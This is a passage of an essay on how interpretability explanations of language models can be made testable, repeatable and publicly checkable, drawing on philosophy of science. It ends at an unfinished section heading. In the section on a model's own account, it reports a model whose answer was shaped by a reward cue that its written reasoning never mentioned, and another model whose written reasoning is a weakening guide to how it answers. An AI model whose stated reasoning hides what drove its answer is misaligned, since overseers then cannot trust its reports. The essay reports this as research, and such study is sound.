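# Testability and public checkability of interpretability explanations

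## What interpretability explanations say

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. Its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, seeks to translate a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, *Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025). The work is necessary because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. Developers choose a general structure, and an automatic training procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can read them all, but they come with no description of what they are for.

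An interpretability explanation is a statement about what some part of a model's internals represents or does, or about how several parts together produce a behaviour. Most explanations take one of three forms: a short label for one internal feature, an account of a circuit of parts, or a passage of text decoded from the model's internal numbers. All of them go beyond the observations they are based on, and how far they go determines what would prove them wrong.

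### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts how a text continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them, so the list at each position comes to hold information about the preceding text as well as its own token. The model then uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The model writes an answer by adding one token to the text and repeating the process.

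A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with each input, so they are the natural place to look for how the model handles a particular sentence. In raw form, they are unreadable lists of decimals, often thousands per token at every layer.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers contain *attention heads* and *neurons*. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head computes how much attention to give each earlier token and copies information mainly from those that receive the most. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many interpretability studies use, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Neurons work at one position at a time. Each neuron combines the numbers in the list into a single number, its own activation, which sets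 how strongly it adds a fixed pattern back into the list.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers have tried to explain image-recognition models by finding out what each neuron responds to. Some neurons matched recognisable things, such as curves, while others did not seem to match anything in particular. One well-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have found many in language models too.

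The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model has to represent more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes these patterns as directions in activation space, the space of all possible values of the neurons' activations. Suppose a model has two neurons, and references to doctors produce the activations (1, 0), references to rivers produce (0, 1), and French text produces (1, 1). The two neurons then represent three properties, and the first neuron is active for both doctors and French text, which are unrelated.

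A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate such mixtures. As *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it, an encoder turns the activation into a longer list, with one number for each feature in a learned dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the original activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active on any one token. In the made-up case, a dictionary with three features rewrites (1, 1) as "French text" alone. But an English sentence about a doctor on a river would also produce (1, 1), and the autoencoder would still label it "French text" because that takes one feature instead of two. Exact collisions should be rarer in a real model with thousands of neurons, but the preference for few features still comes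 from the method and may not reflect how the model under study works. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an autoencoder's features are not the only possible way to divide up a model's activity.

Since October 2026 researchers have argued over whether a second network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons gradually coming to detect related things, rather than to superposition. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which contains no "iy" but is what "diy" stands for. He estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an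 Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and other Goodfire colleagues (2026) support his view with experiments on a related model, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. Within a model family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if nearly every neuron has a function people can understand, fully explaining one predicted token could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons.

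The dispute does not change the form of the claims. A *feature* can be a neuron or a direction in activation space that someone takes to represent one property of the input or output. In practice, though, a claim about an autoencoder's feature is primarily about the autoencoder, which is a second network, and it applies to the model only as far as the autoencoder's reconstruction is good.

### Feature labels

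A *feature label* is a short description of what activates a feature, such as "active on references to doctors". To write one, researchers typically run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature, and ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common.

Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly all mention doctors. Someone who labels the feature "doctors" based on these passages is claiming that all other passages that mention doctors will activate it and that passages without doctors will not. The twenty passages don't show whether the feature also responds to nurses, to the word "hospital", to people with a doctorate, or only to the letters "Dr" before a surname. Each possibility implies different activations on passages that nobody has looked at yet.

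The cat-and-car neuron is a real case of this. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. "Cat faces and car fronts" and "V shapes" may both fit the same collection of pictures, in which case a researcher who has only those pictures cannot choose between them. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a V-shaped object that is neither a cat nor a car.

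A label of this sort also leaves out how the rest of the model uses the feature. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John" on two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatically written label covers only when it activates and does not mention John. Claims about when a feature activates and claims about its effect on the output need separate evidence.

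### Circuit accounts

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". In 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher score than the other name.

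Wang and colleagues attribute most of this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. At the end of the sentence, the last group, the Name Mover Heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Wang and colleagues first observed that the Name Mover Heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, and that the more attention they give a name, the more strongly they push the output towards it. The claim that these heads copy names is broader, because it covers any name a head might attend to. They therefore calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three Name Mover Heads, that name was among the top five predicted tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

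The account of the whole circuit makes further predictions. If these heads are mainly responsible for the model's performance on the task, the model should still manage it with the other heads disabled. If the heads pass information along in the stated order, disturbing the early ones should change the attention of the later ones. An account could list the right parts but be wrong about what one of them does, or describe every part correctly but be wrong about how they connect. This account explicitly covers attention heads only. Disabling all the neuron layers after the first left the model unable to do the task, so those neurons contribute something that the account does not describe.

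### Text decoded from an activation

Skilled people need a lot of time to interpret labels and circuits. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that turns a single activation directly into a few paragraphs of prose. A trained copy of the model takes the activation and writes the description. Training favours descriptions from which a second copy can rebuild the activation.

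In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that opens "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The text decoded at the line break, before the model had written the second line, repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers conclude that the model already represented a plan for the rhyme at the line break.

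The only observation is that the decoder produced these words from this activation. The conclusion that the model under study encodes the coming rhyme at that point and uses it to write the line could still be false. The decoder is itself a language model, and it might well produce "rabbit" from traces of a carrot and a line ending in "grab it", even if the activation contains no plan.

Readers can easily check some statements in decoded text by comparing them with the input. For example, the decoded text for the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the input. Statements about the model's plans cannot be checked this way. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, warns that decoded text could also contain made-up claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to detect.

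### The model's own account is something else

Decoded text reads like a person thinking aloud, so readers can easily confuse it with the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. That reasoning is part of the model's output, generated one token at a time like any other text, and it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a clear example of a mismatch. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. With nothing else in the prompt, the model always gave an odd number. When they added a line of code in which even numbers earn a reward, it almost always gave an even one, such as 42, which shows that the line shaped its answer. The model never mentioned the reward for even numbers, but the decoded text did.

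An explanation of a model's internals is a claim about its activations and what they do. Whether the claim is true depends on those activations, whatever the model writes about itself. Whether a model reports its reasoning honestly is a separate question. The difference matters in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes its written reasoning a poorer guide to how it reaches its answers.

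### Why a convincing story is not yet evidence

Even experienced researchers have misread the attractive pictures that interpretability produces. In 2019 Cammarata and his colleague Chris Olah found a circuit in the image-recognition model InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread out into a set of dog neurons. They took this as an example of superposition, in which the network stored the car feature among unrelated neurons and later neurons read it back out. The circuit became the field's standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now writes that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. The original explanation depended on what later layers did, which the picture did not show. His new interpretation also calls for caution, since he presents it as a working hypothesis and Chris Potts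 of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

Stories like the one about the hidden car are easy to produce. A model has thousands of features, so a researcher can nearly always find a few that look meaningful, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list such cherry-picking among the field's main problems. People, and language models that write labels, are also good at finding a common theme in almost any set of passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for labels did not separate models trained on text from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. If a label can score well on a network that has no concept of a doctor, a good score is weak evidence that the label is correct.

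### Interventions

Looking at activations can show that a model contains information, but as Hu and colleagues stress, that information may play no part in the behaviour. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can perform an *intervention*, in which they change an internal activation while the model runs and observe what happens to the output.

*Ablation* removes a part's contribution. Setting the part's activation to zero is a crude way to do this. Later parts of the network may rely on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head passes on, while keeping the information that it passes on a name.

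*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher might run GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, store the activations, and then run the model on a version with different names, where "Mary" is no longer likely. The researcher then repeats the second run with one head's activation taken from the first. If "Mary" becomes likely again, that head carries information about which name to produce.

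If changing a part of a model changes its output, the part matters, but this does not by itself show what the part does, since several different roles could lead to the same change. The absence of an effect is just as hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated the Name Mover Heads, other heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it. Someone who looked only at the model's answers might have concluded that the Name Mover Heads contributed little, when they did most of the copying in the intact model.

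## What philosophy of science asks of an explanation

A correct explanation of the Name Mover Heads could have looked wrong because other heads took over. Scientists in older fields have often had similar problems, with predictions failing or succeeding for reasons unrelated to the theory they were testing. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what a test can establish, and interpretability researchers have taken much of their vocabulary from that debate.

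### Knowing how to run the test

The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s, at first held that a sentence about the world has meaning only if somebody could verify it. Rudolf Carnap, a member, gave up that view in *Testability and Meaning* (1936). A law of physics covers endlessly many cases, so nobody can check them all. Even "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" implies an unlimited number of predictions about what further looking, touching and chemical analysis would find. Observations can therefore only raise or lower confidence in a sentence, which Carnap calls confirming or disconfirming it. Like a law, a feature label such as "active on references to doctors" cannot be fully verified, because it covers every passage that anyone could write.

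Carnap then separates two properties that people easily run together. A sentence is *confirmable* if we know which observations would count for it or against it. It is *testable* if we also know a method for producing such observations. The method needs a test condition that the experimenter can bring about at will, and a result that the experimenter already knows how to recognise. In Carnap's example, the claim is that a liquid has a temperature of 100°. The test condition is that someone puts a mercury thermometer into the liquid, stirs, and waits until the mercury stops moving. The result is that the mercury stands at the mark for 100. Carnap writes this as

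Q1 → (Q3 ↔ Q2),

where Q1 is the test condition, Q2 the result and Q3 the property in question. If the test condition holds, the liquid has the property exactly when the result appears. If nobody brings about the test condition, the formula leaves the temperature open.

The claim that a Name Mover Head copies names fits this pattern well. Q3 is the claim itself, Q1 is the calculation of what the head would write if it attended only to a given name, and Q2 is that the name is among the top five predicted tokens.

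Carnap also describes a claim that is confirmable but not testable. Suppose that some people who catch a certain disease develop a symptom and others do not, and physicians want to know which group each healthy person would fall into. If the physicians cannot produce the disease, they can only wait until someone falls ill. But if they discover that everyone in the first group has some chemical property of the blood and nobody in the second group has it, they can test anyone by checking for that property.

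Most claims about activations are testable in Carnap's sense, because anyone with the weights can run the model on any text. Claims about rare behaviour may not be. For example, "This feature becomes active when the model intends to deceive its developers" is confirmable but not testable as long as nobody knows how to make a model intend this. A person without the weights cannot create the test conditions for any claim about activations, whether the behaviour is rare or common.

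Carnap adds that there is no general rule for how much confirmation is enough. Accepting or rejecting a sentence always involves a decision, though the observations often make it an easy one. Setting a pass mark for an explanation is such a decision, and researchers who set the mark after seeing the results can choose whichever one suits them.

### Claims that could turn out false

Karl Popper agrees that nobody can verify a law, but in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that observations can refute one. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black swan disproves it. He therefore requires that experience be able to refute a scientific theory. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this standard, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not. The more possible observations a statement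 rules out, the more information it gives about the world.

The label "active on doctors and in some other contexts" resembles the second weather forecast, because no passage could refute it. Real labels are rarely that empty, but "medical or professional contexts" rules out far fewer activations than "doctors" does, so it is less likely to be wrong and also less informative.

In his lecture *Science* (1957), Popper recalls what led him to this view as a student in Vienna in 1919. The psychologist Alfred Adler explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. On Adler's theory, both men feel inferior and need to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that the theory would fail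 to explain. He once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to fit. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience".

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear shifted slightly outwards in photographs taken during an eclipse. If Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition had found no shift, that would have counted strongly against the theory. Popper concludes that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else. He concedes in a footnote that older physics could account for about half of the shift, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its direction.

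People who label features are often closer to Adler's situation than to Einstein's, because once they have a theme in mind, they can usually fit the next passage to it. Popper's remedy is to agree beforehand on which observations would refute the claim.

He admits that people can always escape a refutation by changing a definition or adding an assumption, so he proposes a rule that scientists should not rescue a theory in this way. Suppose the "doctors" feature is active on a passage about bridge engineers, and the researcher changes the label to "doctors and other professionals". The new label may well be right, but it must be tested on new passages, because the researcher chose it to fit the one about engineers.

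### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* (1906) that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. To derive a prediction from it, they need other hypotheses, including those that explain how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that at least one of the hypotheses they used is false, but not which one.

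One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny, very fast projectiles. Together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, the theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Many people thought this refuted the projectile theory. Duhem replies that the mistake might equally lie in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion, and that physicists could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to try.

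Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect a patient and has to infer the cause from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel. Interpretability researchers seem closer to watchmakers, since they can read and change every number in the model, but their predictions also depend on extra assumptions. For example, the prediction that GPT-2 small would fail without its Name Mover Heads assumed both that these heads copy the name and that no other heads would start copying it in their place. The second assumption was false, and the researchers could discover this because they could inspect the other heads directly, a kind of inspection unavailable to Duhem's physicist.

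If researchers can always blame an extra assumption, a failed prediction no longer seems to refute a theory. Imre Lakatos offered the best-known answer in a 1970 essay on research programmes. He judged a developing series of theories instead of a single one. Scientists protect a core of central ideas and adjust the assumptions around it when predictions fail. Lakatos accepted this if the adjusted theory made new predictions and at least some came true, and he called such a programme progressive. A programme degenerates when its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already know. A favourite example of success was Halley's comet, which returned as Edmond Halley had predicted using Newton's theory.

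By this standard, "other heads took over" is an acceptable way to defend the Name Mover account because it leads to new predictions. Particular heads must start copying the name after the ablation, and disabling those heads too should do further damage. Saying only that "the network compensates somehow" would give researchers nothing new to test.

### How hard the test was

Popper wrote that a theory earns credit by withstanding severe tests, though he denied that passing them makes it true or even probable. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo later made severity central to her account of evidence, beginning with *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). In her view, data are good evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Severity therefore depends on how well the test procedure catches errors, and in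 simple cases one can calculate it.

Suppose a researcher tests the label "doctors" for a feature using 20 unrelated passages about nurses, hospitals and medicines, none of which mentions a doctor. She decides in advance that the label fails if more than one passage activates the feature. A true doctor feature that is active by accident on 1% of such passages would pass about 98% of the time. A feature that responds to medical topics in general, and is active on 30% of the passages, would pass less than 1% of the time, so passing is strong evidence against that kind of feature. But a feature that responds to doctors and occasionally to nurses might be active on only 5% of the passages. It would pass about 74% of the time, so the test would usually miss that error.

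A test can thus be severe for one possible error and weak for another. For instance, twenty top passages that all mention doctors do little to rule out the rival label "medicine". Automatic label scores do not separate trained models from random ones, so they are not a severe test of whether a network has learned a concept at all.

### Tests that other people can repeat

A single laboratory could meet all these standards in private, but Popper thought that science needs more. In a passage that Idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) reproduces, he writes that objectivity comes from scientists' "friendly-hostile co-operation", not from their individual efforts to be objective. If a scientist is fully convinced of a theory, competitors will take that conviction as a challenge. Carnap reports in the second part of his essay, from 1937, that Popper also required that different people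 be able to test, by observation, the basic statements on which everything else rests.

In *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies* (2010), Gualtiero Piccinini turns this idea into a definition. He calls a method public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. His example of a method that is not public is a set of instructions for seeing auras. You place someone against a white background, concentrate on the middle of their forehead for at least 30 seconds, and wait for a coloured halo to appear at the edge of your vision. Some people who follow these instructions report a halo, but most would not. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Divergence and the Publicity of Scientific Methods* (2002), Piccinini uses the term "epistemic divergence" for the danger that investigators will give different answers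 to the same question because their methods are not public.

One objection is that scientists accept many results that nobody has repeated. A lone astronomer may record an event that no one else saw and that will not happen again. In *Should Scientific Methods and Data be Public?* on The Brains Blog, Piccinini recounts that the philosopher Allan Franklin raised a similar point at a conference, that some experiments are too difficult or expensive to do twice.

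Piccinini replies that the principle requires that methods be repeatable, not that anyone repeat them. Other astronomers would have seen the same event if they had been watching, and we have reason to believe this because many people share the astronomer's skills. People who see auras, by contrast, cannot teach unbiased observers to see them. The reply is convincing for astronomy, but it depends on what "repeatable" means, and Piccinini grants that much depends on what counts as possible and who counts as an investigator. A company that explains a model's internals but keeps the weights to itself can say that outsiders *would* get the same answer. Outsiders who have used the same method on open models have some grounds to believe this, but none of them has examined the model in question.

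Agreement also doesn't make up for a weak test. If ten teams score the same label with the same undemanding procedure, they will probably agree even if the label is wrong.

### Four questions for an explanation

Each of these standards can catch a faulty explanation that meets the others. For practical purposes they come down to four questions.

The first question, which comes from Carnap and Popper, is whether the claim could fail. A claim is testable if some possible observation, stated in advance, would count against it. Carnap's stricter demand, that somebody must know how to produce the observation, reappears in the fourth question.

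The second question is whether the claim faced a real risk of failing a test, as Popper, Lakatos and Mayo all require in different ways. A claim can be testable and still have faced only tests it was almost certain to pass.

The third question is whether rival explanations fail the same test. On Mayo's account, this has to be asked because a test that exposes one error may miss another. Duhem's problem also raises the question, because a surprising result often has several possible explanations.

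A claim is publicly checkable if people independent of its authors can repeat the test and should get the same answer.

Here is how the claim that the Name Mover Heads copy names does on the test described earlier:

| Question | Answer for this claim and test |
|---|---|
| Could it fail? | Yes. The heads might have written something other than the name they attended to. |
| Was it put at real risk? | Yes. An average head would usually have failed. |
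| Do its rivals fail the same test? | Not all of them. A head that copies any word it attends to, not only names, would also pass. |
| Can a stranger repeat it? | Yes. OpenAI has released the weights of GPT-2 small. |

The third answer shows that the next experiment should repeat the same calculation with words that are not names, but it does not refute the claim.

### How the standards entered interpretability

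Interpretability researchers began quoting Popper when most of them worked on image models. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that their colleagues relied on intuition and attractive pictures, and rarely formulated hypotheses that could fail. They also found that many studies did not state what result to expect if the explanation was wrong.

Leavitt and Morcos's main case was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most for a model's decision. A map for a picture of a cat might highlight the ears, leading a viewer to conclude that the model recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos review a 2018 study in which Adebayo and colleagues reset the models' weights to random values or trained the models on shuffled labels. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also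 often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture and has no access to the model.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the saliency maps looked right because people find edges meaningful. The maps had passed the test of looking sensible, but a method that ignored the model could pass it too. In one experiment, saliency maps did not help participants predict how a model would answer questions about images, and in a later one they helped only a little.

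The second case was pictures of what a single neuron responds to. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for this neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static, and anyone who relied on that picture would be wrong about what activates the neuron.

These criticisms are now partly out of date, since many researchers have moved from looking at pictures to intervening on models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes defining mechanistic interpretability as the practice of producing explanations that are falsifiable, as well as model-level, ontic and causal-mechanistic. Roughly, such explanations could turn out false, are about the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, and describe how causes lead step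 by step to the behaviour.

Their notion of *explanatory faithfulness* shows what could make an explanation false. An explanation that describes a model's computation as a series of stages implies values s₁, s₂, and so on for the activations at each layer. It is faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches the model's actual activation xᵢ. Matching the output is not enough. For example, a machine could add 5 and 7 by counting up from 5 or by looking up the answer in a table, and get 12 either way. Someone who explained a counting machine as a look-up table would predict its answers perfectly but be wrong about the steps.

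This standard is more demanding than agreement on outputs, which might satisfy an instrumentalist, who asks only that a theory predict well. To apply it, researchers must set a numerical threshold for "closely" and specify which stage of the explanation corresponds to which layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes unfalsifiable results from the field, but it doesn't make anyone's results falsifiable.

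They are more optimistic about repetition because interpretability researchers, unlike physicists working with imprecise instruments, can read activations exactly and repeat an experiment perfectly. This is true only for people who have the model, and it covers only the measurement, since two researchers can disagree about what the same numbers mean.

When explanations fit equally well, testing alone may not decide between them, and philosophers have long appealed to *explanatory virtues* such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect explanation with compression. They say that a good explanation captures the regularities in a large set of observations in a much shorter form, but that compression is not sufficient, since a compressed computer file does not help anyone understand the original. In a companion paper from the same year, they use explanatory virtues to evaluate interpretability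 methods. These virtues can guide the choice between explanations that survive testing, but a simple, unified explanation can still be false.

The most recent attempt to apply these standards is blunter. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want to use interpretability to evaluate models, in addition to measuring how well they perform. For that purpose, they argue, its claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods:

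| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must make their decisions through concepts that experts chose beforehand, such as visible signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. "Attention" means reading a model's attention patterns as an explanation of its answer. Probing means training a small classifier to detect a property from a model's activations. None of the four families meets all three standards.

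The paper supports some of these ratings better than others. Lee and colleagues criticise sparse autoencoders, citing evidence that the features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a refusal feature identified in chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text. They also object that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, and that the same change can have different effects on similar inputs. But they give no rule for turning such evidence into "yes", "maybe" or "no", so another team could fill in the table differently. Rating whole families also hides a lot of variation. A sparse autoencoder feature with a vague label and one with a precise label and a pass mark belong to the same family, but only the second is clearly falsifiable.

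In the middle column, Lee and colleagues count a method as reproducible if it finds the same mechanism when someone runs it again and the interpretation still holds on unfamiliar inputs. They do not ask whether an independent team could obtain the model and repeat the work, so the "yes" for probing does not answer Piccinini's question.

They do take rival explanations seriously. In one of their examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has to choose a gender for the doctor. Suppose that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model write the masculine "el" could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model is biased. Both readings fit all the training data, so repeating the measurement on that data can't separate them. Separating them requires an unfamiliar sentence,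 about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is not.

### Tolerance for young research programmes

Many interpretability researchers would reply that their field is too young for such standards. If they had to state in advance what result each idea must achieve to pass, they would drop promising ideas before learning how to test them.

Philosophers of science largely accept starting from untested ideas. Popper held that there is no logical method for having new ideas, and that nearly all scientific theories began as something like myths. He mentions Empedocles, an ancient Greek philosopher whose story of how living things arose anticipated evolution by trial and error. Carnap's physicians were right to keep using their untested distinction while they waited for a blood test. Lakatos asked critics to be lenient with new research programmes, because a good one may need years before its predictions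 start to succeed. Leavitt and Morcos, despite their complaints, call intuition essential and want researchers to start from it.

Lakatos did not say how long this leniency should last. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard without a time limit excludes nothing, since a programme in decline might always recover. Lakatos accepted that a scientist may reasonably stay with a failing programme, but insisted that its supporters admit its record.

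That condition sets a usable limit on tolerance. Popper grants that an untestable theory may be important, but denies that it can claim the support of evidence. We can therefore tolerate people working on such an idea and publishing it as a conjecture, but not citing it as an established finding. The supposed car feature hidden among dog neurons was well worth pursuing in 2019, but using it as the field's standard illustration of superposition required evidence about the later layers, which the original picture did not supply.

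## Stating an explanation so that it can fail

Most explanations begin as loose ideas, such as "this feature is about doctors". Nobody can test that sentence, because "about" could mean several things and no result clearly contradicts it. To make it testable, researchers have to say what they are describing, which inputs the explanation covers, and what result would make them give it up.

### The parts of a testable claim

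A testable claim about a model's internals has five parts. For a doctor feature, with invented numbers, they might be:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | One numbered feature in a named autoencoder for a named model |
| Inputs covered | English news articles |
| Predicted quantity | Number of passages on which the feature's activation exceeds 1.0 |
| Pass mark | At least 180 of 200 passages that mention a doctor, and at most 10 of 200 medical passages that don't |
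| Refuting result | Fewer than 160 of the first 200, or more than 20 of the second |

Anything between the last two rows is inconclusive. If a researcher leaves out one of the parts, a bad result becomes easier to explain away. Without a list of inputs, for example, the researcher can dismiss any passage that contradicts the explanation as the wrong kind of text.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a loose idea into a claim that can fail. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where feature-selective neurons respond mainly to one kind of thing and a DNN is a deep neural network. Nothing could refute this, since "foundation" has no clear meaning. Their second version predicts only that such neurons exist, which would reveal little even if true. The third predicts that ablating them will make the network less accurate. The fourth predicts that ablating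 neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network stores curves as a pattern across many neurons, in which case removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. Even this version sets no threshold for success, so two people could look at the same graph and disagree about whether the damage was "proportional".

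*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asks AI agents for hypotheses about one part of a circuit. Each hypothesis must specify what the part computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes to later parts. If an agent's earlier hypothesis failed, the agent must also explain why.

The choice of which object to explain is itself a guess. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers who find something interesting in a single neuron tend to assume that single neurons are the right level for the whole explanation. They recommend checking the levels above and below, for instance by testing whether a group of neurons still carries the information without the selective neuron.

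### Four strengths of claim

"The model represents doctors here" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one before. Hu and colleagues distinguish them using examples from neuroscience, where the same problems arose earlier.

The weakest claim is that a model's activations contain a piece of information, such as whether a text mentions a doctor. A researcher can support this claim by training a small classifier to tell from the activations whether a text does. The claim fails if the classifier does no better than chance on new texts.

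The claim that a model uses information is stronger than the claim that the information can be read from its activity. Researchers can read the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person categorises the object. In a language model, researchers can test whether the model uses the information by intervening on it.

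The claim that a part plays a particular role is stronger still. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, yet birds that permanently lose the region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect does not show what the silenced region does. A claim about a role therefore has to predict which later quantities will change, in what direction, and which will stay the same. Even a correct prediction about the output may not be enough. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends weakening a claim if the unmodified model does not use the proposed pathway, even when the feature's label and the effect of changing it both look right.

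The strongest claim is that the parts are organised in a particular way. In mice preparing a movement, both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Together, these results suggest that each half can keep the plan going alone and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half could have shown.

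Researchers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. It used three levels of evidence: correlations, effects of interventions, and statements about what would have happened in a particular case. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached. Typical cases were "encodes" for something a classifier could only detect, and "the circuit" for one set of parts whose removal changed the output.

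The exact figure is uncertain. An AI model made the main annotations, and when seven models repeated the work with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also classify the key verb, "encodes", inconsistently. Their annotation rules put it at the highest level, while their checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. They warn against treating the figure as evidence that the findings are wrong, but it does show that a verb alone is a poor way to tell readers how strong a claim is. In the last item on their checklist, they ask researchers to say what a claim applies to "and not beyond", such as GPT-2 small and English grammar.

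### Doctor or male?

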